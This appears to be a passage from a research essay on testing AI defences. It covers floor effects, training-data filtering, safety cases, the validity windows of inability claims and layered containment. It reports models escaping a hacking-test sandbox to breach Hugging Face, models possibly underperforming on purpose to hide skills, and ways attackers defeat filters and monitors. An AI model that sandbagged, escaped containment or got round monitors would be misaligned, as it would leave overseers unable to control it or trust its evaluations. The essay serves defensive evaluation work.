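| 0.9 | 35% | practically zero | 17% |
| 0.99 | 90% | practically zero | 45% |

A researcher who tests the weakest of these attackers 200 times will probably see no successes, with or without the defence. After 200 failures in a row, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. That bound is correct for this attacker, whose true rate is 0.1%, but it does not apply to an attacker who gets each step right 99% of the time and would succeed in nine attempts out of ten.

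Running more trials is rarely practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the defence halves the success rate, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need almost 50,000 trials with the defence and as many without it. With the attacker that has a 0.9 chance of success at each step, about 100 of each would be enough.

The floor also hides progress. When an attacker's chance of success at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the success rate of the whole attack rises by less than three percentage points. An equal improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 points. A defender who looks only at completed attacks would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the attacker's skill had grown steadily.

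Test rules can also create a floor. Suppose the weakest attacker notices when a step has failed and can retry it once. Its success rate per step rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the whole attack then works 5.6% of the time instead of 0.1%. Real attackers can often retry, so a test that forbids retries may make a defence look much stronger than it is.

Rathi and Radford (2026) ran into this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to train models that know little about medicine. They wanted to compare these with ordinary models on medical exam questions, but their smaller ordinary models did so badly that the comparison showed nothing about the method. They therefore used the exams only for their largest models and measured the rest by how well they predicted the words of medical articles. This measure picks up small differences that a right-or-wrong score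 misses, but a model that predicts medical text well may not be able to answer medical questions.

### Other effects of size

Some experiments use copies of one model as both attacker and defender, such as one copy that hides a message and another that looks for it. Choosing a smaller model then weakens both sides. If success depends mainly on the capability gap between attacker and defender, as Panfilov and colleagues' study of models of many sizes suggests, such a test gives roughly the same result at every size, because the gap is always zero. It cannot show what happens when a new model attacks a two-year-old one.

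Trends can also bend or reverse as models get larger, as they did for Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers. Training can push a result in the opposite direction from size, as it did with controllability. Extending a straight-line trend from three small models can therefore give the wrong prediction for a larger one.

Large models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. This matters most when the attacker is a model acting on its own. A model that recognises a decoy may leave it alone and still attack a real system. Small models are probably less likely to recognise a test, so their behaviour in one may better predict their own behaviour in use. Researchers who switch to a larger model to avoid the floor effect may make it more likely that the model recognises the test.

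### Removing knowledge from the training data

Tests on small models can mislead developers who try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by leaving the relevant text out of its training data. The method appeals to developers of open-weight models because users can strip out a model's refusals but cannot easily add knowledge it never had. The attacker would use the same model that the developer is trying to protect. A small model learns little from any dangerous text that slips through and is bad at working out what is missing. Both weaknesses make the defence look good in a small-scale test, but larger models may not share them.

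O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering the training data to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on neighbouring topics. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

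The researchers had to adjust their test so that it could show a loss of knowledge. They had stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the standard questions, but always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss.

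O'Brien and colleagues next attacked the filtered models by training them on the material that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Filtering therefore only makes an attack harder, because, as the researchers accept, anyone who can do this could run a few thousand more steps at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, and might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time.

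The researchers also supplied the missing facts in the prompt. They used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers to make questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. A second safeguard, circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, did stop models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards held when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

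O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a fair reply for a model that can barely find an answer in a paragraph, but a much more capable model could combine many papers and explain them to somebody who cannot follow any of them. The experiment tested only one model size, so it cannot show how capable a model must be before the reply stops being true.

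### Does filtering get stronger with scale?

Rathi and Radford compared models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so an article that mentions a disease in passing loses only the medical words.

The effect of filtering was measured as a slowdown in learning. If an unfiltered model needs only a tenth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as a filtered one, filtering has slowed learning tenfold. For the largest model, removing tokens slowed learning more than 7,000-fold, and removing whole documents slowed it about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

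This is evidence against a simple rule that defences of this kind weaken as models grow. However, the slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model, whereas an attacker cares how much the filtered model knows. Filtered models still learn some medicine as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 700,000 times the computing that Rathi and Radford's largest model used. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000, the new model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 100 times as much computing as theirs. The slowdown would have to reach 700,000 just to hold the new model to the level of their largest unfiltered one. (The multiple is invented, but the division works the same way for any other.)

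The trend is less favourable when attackers retrain the model. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered ones, and larger models needed less of this text in proportion to their original training. The proportion fell even faster for models treated with unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering by token removal was the better defence, forcing the attacker to use 13 times as many tokens as unlearning did. But the difficulty of an attack depends on the absolute amount of retraining. If the original training grows 100-fold and the share needed for retraining falls tenfold, the attacker still needs ten times as much retraining. The published ratios do not establish how much a leading model would need.

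Filtering's effectiveness depends heavily on how well the filter identifies the text to remove. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in random errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering more aggressively helped, but the model lost some of its other knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels the critical difficulty for full-sized training sets, because developers have to rely on keyword lists and small classifiers.

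A filter that catches 99% of a million relevant documents lets 10,000 through. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' retraining attack used 24,453 documents. The comparison is loose because an attacker's documents are concentrated, while leaked ones are scattered through a huge amount of other text, but it shows why a small leak could matter to a model that learns efficiently.

Information meant to be kept out of a model's training data sometimes leaks in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Later material can get in through misdated texts or modern introductions to old books. Despite a filter against this, the model learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

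Rathi and Radford warn that the trend they found could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that it finds with a search tool, so they ask for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Their experiment also favoured the defender in one respect, because the models that supplied their labels were far more capable than the models they trained. The developer of the world's best model has no better model to label its data.

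They expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject will write a lot of reasoning that a monitor can read. This is less certain because Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down.

### Could an abler model work out what is missing?

If the text left after filtering held no information about a fact, no model could recover it, however intelligent, just as unlimited computing power cannot break a one-time pad. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot deduce the name of a law passed in 1935. But nobody can check that a training set the size of the web contains no clues, and some facts can be deduced from others. If a page is torn out of a mathematics textbook, an able enough reader can reconstruct the missing theorem from the rest of the book.

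In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and the researchers describe the ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models. They used about 5,000 training examples for each city, probably far more clues than a filter would leave about any one fact.

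*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers taught models facts about fictitious chatbots and then showed them sample answers in training. GPT-4o could use the facts to infer which chatbot had produced the answers, but GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have concluded that models lacked it.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) address the question of removed knowledge more directly in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. They used unlearning to suppress 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave each model programming problems that called for the suppressed algorithm, allowing 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

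| Help given | Algorithms that no model recovered | Average success, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average success, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Average success, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 20 | 6.6% | 30.1% | 35.2% |
| General idea | 4 of 20 | 13.3% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 0 of 20 | 46.6% | 72.5% | 73.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current systems have limited ability to make fundamental inventions. They treat the success rates without help as a rough upper bound, since unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm. The bound is fair for these three models but less convincing for current systems in general, because much more capable models existed when the paper came out. Even for these models, no success in 128 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

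The two Qwen models in the table have the same number of parameters, but the one trained to reason at length succeeded more than four times as often without help. A model's size is therefore only a rough guide to what it can reconstruct.

Stronger models have already done better on a related task, recovering a complete scientific law from data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested fourteen models, whose success rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o mini to 42% for GPT-6. GPT-6 was not simply remembering, because it still recovered the full law 39% of the time on the 46 of 118 tasks where no model could recite the published formula before seeing any data. However, it was given data to work from, while a model that lacks a piece of knowledge might first have to collect data.

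Levine and colleagues also tested their historical model on programming in Python, a task much further from its training. They showed it a few sample programs and gave it 100 tries at each problem. It did far worse than a modern model of the same design, and its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the samples. For example, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus. Its success rate rose slowly but steadily with model size, though nobody knows how far that trend continues.

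These results suggest that filtering protects facts that somebody had to observe for longer than it protects methods that a model can derive. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, and general behaviour such as rudeness, which filtering does not reliably prevent. For a subject that mixes observed facts with derivable methods, a developer would need to know which an attacker lacks. Even for observed facts, the protection is weaker if the model can search the web.

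### Designing a better test

The easiest improvement is to also run the attack without the defence. If an attacker succeeds in 70 of 200 trials without the defence and in none of 200 with it, the defence has cut this attacker's success rate from about 35% to at most about 1.5%, and a floor effect cannot explain that drop. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of check and found that their two reasoning models could solve nearly all the problems before unlearning.

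Tests of jailbreak defences are harder to check for mistakes than tests of image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues explain that an attacker who may change anything in an image can always fool a classifier by swapping in a different picture, so a test in which even that attacker fails must contain a mistake. Automated attacks on language models, however, often fail even against models with no defence. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to reveal a secret only when the input contains a particular trigger, so that researchers know a successful attack exists and can see whether the attacker finds it. Even if a defence holds in a test checked this way, the result doesn't prove that it would hold against the same attacker after they had studied it, or against a stronger one.

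A person can also help a weak attacker. If the person carries out five of the ten steps, an attacker that gets each remaining step right half the time succeeds in 3.1% of attempts, or about six times in 200 trials. Researchers can also start the attacker at different points in the attack, estimate its success rate at each step, and calculate how often an attacker with better odds would succeed. That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that better models improve at all of them. It would overestimate the attacker's success if one step stayed hard for better models, and underestimate it if a model found a shortcut.

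It is hard to know how much help to give a model in these tests. Zhao and colleagues' step-by-step hints raised Gemma's success with one algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices, from zero to 88%. But because the hints explain the algorithm, this result shows that the model can carry it out, not that it could invent it. Feedback from a checking model stopped the attackers from giving up early and raised their success rates, but didn't help them succeed with any additional algorithm. Retraining, another form of help, worked well on CAPTCHAs. Nobody knows how much help would make a small model perform like the next generation of models, and an attacker that fails even with help may have failed because it was given the wrong kind.

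Researchers who have no strong attacker can use a weaker target instead, to keep the capability gap realistic. Suppose the concern is an attacker that scores 0.95 on MMLU-Pro against a target that scores 0.80, but the best attacker available scores only 0.62. To keep the same gap in logits, the researchers would need a target that scores about 0.26. Such a weak target may fail for reasons that would not affect a better one. It may also look safer than it should, as the OpenAI models did when they had too little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. The method doesn't help where absolute ability decides the outcome, such as when a student needs an open model just good enough to write an essay.

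Rathi and Radford used a tiny model with 13 million parameters to label text for their filter, then trained larger classifiers on its imperfect labels. The classifier for single tokens became better than the model that labelled its training data, but the one for whole documents did not. A developer without a stronger model to do the labelling might therefore still be able to build a good filter, though nobody has shown this at the size where it would matter.

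Testing models of several sizes and reporting the trend with its uncertainty is the most informative remedy, but also the most expensive. The two Qwen models are a reason to plot results against measured ability as well as size. Researchers can also set their largest model aside, predict its result from the smaller ones, and check the prediction. A correct prediction shows that the trend extends to that model, but it doesn't rule out a reversal beyond it, and the systems that worry defenders most are usually outside the tested range.

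None of these methods helps with a model that recognises a test. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could filter out text about how researchers evaluate and monitor models, including the decoys they use, so that a model knows less about what tests look like. This proposal is untried and depends on the same imperfect filters, and a capable model might still infer from clues in the task that somebody was testing it.

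## How long a claim of inability stays valid

A developer that wants to release a model can use test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers revise a safety case from the start of a system's development until they take the system out of service.

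*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares arguments that an AI is safe to arguments that a robber won't steal a nearby diamond. An inability argument is like claiming that the robber is an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. A control argument is like claiming that he is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument is like claiming that he would not steal it even if he could.

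Strictly defined, an inability argument does not rely on any safeguards and must hold even if anyone could download the model. Arguments that rely on content filters or monitors are control arguments. A control argument also depends on an inability, because the developer must show that neither users nor the model can get past the safeguards. Both kinds of argument can therefore go out of date as models improve.

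### From a test result to a claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. In its main example, the developer claims that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Nobody can safely test this on a real power station, so testers use hacking exercises instead. The table starts with the test result and works upwards.

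| What the developer claims | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the apprentice's level on the exercises | The testers made a mistake or misread the results |
| The testers drew out everything the model can do | They used poor prompts, tools or training data, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| The exercises predict success against real infrastructure | The developer chose exercises that the model fails, or separate exercises miss how skills combine |
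| The tests cover the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Monitoring would catch new kinds of attack in time | Harm comes too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |

Clymer and colleagues suggest checking the second claim by training the model on human demonstrations of the exercises. A model that still fails probably lacks the skill, although it might be able to succeed by a method the demonstrations did not show.

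The fourth claim allows a developer to test only the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that models acquire skills in roughly the order that people find them difficult. But reasoning models that solved hard mathematics problems could not keep their reasoning in lowercase letters, so that order may be unreliable.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability instead. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that the whole argument holds. The other 41% is the chance that at least one claim is false, which would not necessarily lead to a disaster. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 98% sure of each claim.

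They also note that the template measures how much a model raises an attacker's skill, not how many more attacks it makes possible. A model that made expert attacks 1,000 times cheaper without raising any attacker's skill could pass every test in the table.

### Putting a date on the claim

Clymer and colleagues limit a safety case to a deployment window, the period in which the developer may operate the system. The developer must show that the model will stay incapable throughout the window, even as it learns or as people modify it. Extending the window requires a new assessment, much as a nuclear plant has to renew its licence.

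A rough calculation can suggest how long such a window might be. Suppose testers measure a skill at level *m*, harm becomes possible at level *L*, and the skill of the best models doubles every *D* months. The time left is then

*t* = *D* × log₂(*L* / *m*)

If the measured skill is a quarter of the dangerous level, it must double twice to reach that level. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. AISI's estimate of the doubling time in May 2026 was about 4 months, and METR's older estimate for 2019–2025 was about 7 months. The times in the table are calculated from these rates and are not forecasts for any particular skill.

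| Measured skill, as a share of the dangerous level | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| One quarter | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| One sixteenth | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months |

Widening the safety margin extends the life of a claim of inability less than proportionally. A model at a sixteenth of the dangerous level has four times the safety margin of a model at a quarter of that level, but the claim stays valid only twice as long.

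Measurement errors use up the margin quickly. If the testers drew out only half of the model's real skill, that uses up one of the two doublings. If harm also becomes possible at half the skill level they assumed, that uses up the other, and the claim was already false when they made it.

These dates apply to claims about the best models. A particular model does not become four times as skilled by itself, although users can improve it with better tools or further training. A claim that one model cannot do something may therefore stay true for years after another model can do it. A defender whose attackers can use any model they can get needs the claim to hold for all of those models. If the attackers have only open-weight models, the defender can add four to seven months to these dates, because such models trail the best closed ones by that long.

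A general doubling time may also be wrong for the skill in question. METR's figures describe the length of task that a model completes half the time, while an attacker who can retry may need far less reliability. Skills also improve at different rates. In Ward and colleagues' study, the time horizon for reasoning without writing doubled every 373 days, so a fourfold margin would have lasted about two years, or 11 to 45 months across their confidence interval. Yet in AISI's tests on mathematics, GPT-6 Astra was about three doublings ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. A defender can't use a trend fitted to many models to predict how far the next one will jump.

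### A claim from June 2026

OpenAI's claims about hacking show how briefly a claim of inability can stay valid. In late June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and parts of an exploit but could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity*, 2026). The security laboratory Irregular also found that Sol struggled with well-defended targets and complete attacks. OpenAI added that no test can cover every real situation.

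In July, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI blamed Sol and an unreleased model, while The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions only an unreleased model. If Sol did take part, the June claim may still have been literally true, because Sol did not act on its own. But the claim would have given little protection, since an attacker can use several models together.

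By 10 August, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, which had no part in the breach, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed that Sol could not complete an attack, but it could not make a similar claim about Astra.

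Tests also missed problems that had more to do with behaviour than with hacking skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during internal use in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access. It could do this because the model was still inside the company. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers cannot do the same with an open model, so they need more foresight when making its safety case.

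### What developers promise to do

Developers have tried several triggers for repeating their tests. OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, as summarised in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, called for new tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. This trigger works if more skill always requires more training. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning now let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and promises to test more frequently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers typically planned to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment.

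Reviews could also follow a fixed schedule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. At the three doubling times above, the best models' skill would grow 1.8-fold to fourfold in six months. Six-monthly reviews could therefore come too late for a claim about what attackers in general can do, though a fixed model changes less.

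OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the "high" level of capability, and also during development for those at the "critical" level. To leave some margin, the company acts before it is certain that a model has reached a level. Coulton, writing in *OpenAI* in December 2025, reported that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a high risk, and it acted before it was certain with Astra in August. Under this approach, doubt about whether a model lacks a capability is enough to require the safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

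Anthropic's assessments rely more on judgment. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, puts the risk of harmful independent action by Claude Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Part of the evidence is that earlier models showed no sign of dangerous aims while in use. Anthropic gives this less weight than before because capability rose more from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, which it considers tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

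In March 2026, OpenAI promised to report controllability, a model's control over its reasoning, in the system cards of its future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It calls this measure a "canary eval" because it is meant to give early warning. The measure showed Astra's sharp rise in controllability, but a system card is published when the model is released, so outsiders learned of the change with no time to prepare. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only a few kinds of control, and that monitoring can fail for other reasons even when controllability stays low.

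On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before large-scale reinforcement learning, not only before release. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert within a set time. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" that is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough, but thought it far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

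OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that all companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore miss some of the progress that a trigger based on training compute also misses.

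### Strong evidence that may fail without warning

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence, enough to justify a release without other arguments. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood argument. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require knowing a model's goals. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever its goals were.

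Clymer and colleagues nevertheless give the argument their lowest rating for scalability. They expect that a system able to automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would have some dangerous skills. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments will eventually fail as well, because once a system's skill is comparable to human experts', testers cannot credibly claim to have found the worst attack it could make.

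A more serious problem is that a developer may not notice when the argument stops being true, because a pass-or-fail test can fail to show progress until the model completes the whole task. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous task and its components.

Even a gradual measure can fail if the model hides its skill. When Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024, they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately. OpenAI now doubts that it could reliably catch Astra doing this secretly. Inability arguments therefore also depend on the model being unable to deceive its testers, and it may learn to do that before it acquires the dangerous skill. The measured skill would then stop rising while the real skill continued towards the dangerous level. Training the model on demonstrations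 may still reveal a hidden skill, and a sudden break in the trend across a family of models would be suspicious.

An argument that a model is trustworthy, rather than incapable of harm, still depends on limits to what models can do. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the company considered, so it relies on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. But it treats the good record of earlier models as evidence largely because it believes they could not have hidden consistent bad aims across so much use. It also judges that Mythos Preview is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about its behaviour.

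An inability argument is therefore most reliable while the margin is wide. If a developer waits until the margin is gone to prepare another argument, it may have no valid argument for a while.

### Replacing a defence or adding another

An owner who knows roughly when a defence will expire can plan to replace it. Suppose a new content filter takes six months to build and attackers' skill doubles every four months. Their skill will grow 2.8-fold during the work, so the owner must start before that skill passes about 35% of the level that would defeat the old filter. If the defence is equipment that takes two years to replace, the owner must start while attackers' skill is below 2% of the level that would defeat it. A test may not detect skill that low because of the floor effect.

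Adding layers of defence requires less foresight, because another layer may hold if one fails earlier than expected. OpenAI uses several, including monitoring, alignment training and sandboxes that isolate models. It now cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason not to rely on sandboxes alone. Extra layers can require more computing power, and Profile reports that OpenAI's monitoring needs about 20% as much as the models being monitored.

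Layers help much less if they share an assumption. Suppose each layer stops nine attacks in ten while models cannot hide their intentions, and there is a 5% chance that they can. The layers are otherwise independent, and those that rely on the assumption stop nothing if it is false. (All the figures are invented.)

| Layers | Attacks that succeed if the assumption is true | If it is false | Overall |
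|---|---|---|---|
| Three that rely on it | 0.1% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Four that rely on it | 0.01% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Three that rely on it and one that does not | 0.01% | 10% | 0.5% |

Adding a fourth layer of the same kind barely changes the overall risk, but adding one of a different kind cuts it tenfold. Multiplying the attacker's success rates against the first three layers in a safety case would give a risk of 0.1%, when the real figure is about 5%.

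Anthropic's first pair of content filters had this weakness, since both missed harmful exchanges whose request and answer each looked innocent alone. The layers of OpenAI's rebuilt containment may share an assumption too. OpenAI places models in sandboxes, isolates them further with virtual machines, and cuts the cluster off from the internet with network and cloud controls. All three layers depend at least partly on software, and the models in the July breach got out by finding flaws in OpenAI's own systems. A model that is very good at finding such flaws threatens every layer, though it still has to find one in each. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the system continuously, so the test attackers improve along with the models that the system has to contain.

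Evidence can share an assumption in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- training did not reward models for subverting safeguards;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it in internal use;
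- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the last claim is false, the two before it become less certain, because testers and monitors may have missed attempts. The claim about training is less affected, because assessors can inspect the training data and rewards directly.

Owners can look for such links, for instance by hiding the chain of thought from every monitor at once and seeing which attacks the remaining defences catch.
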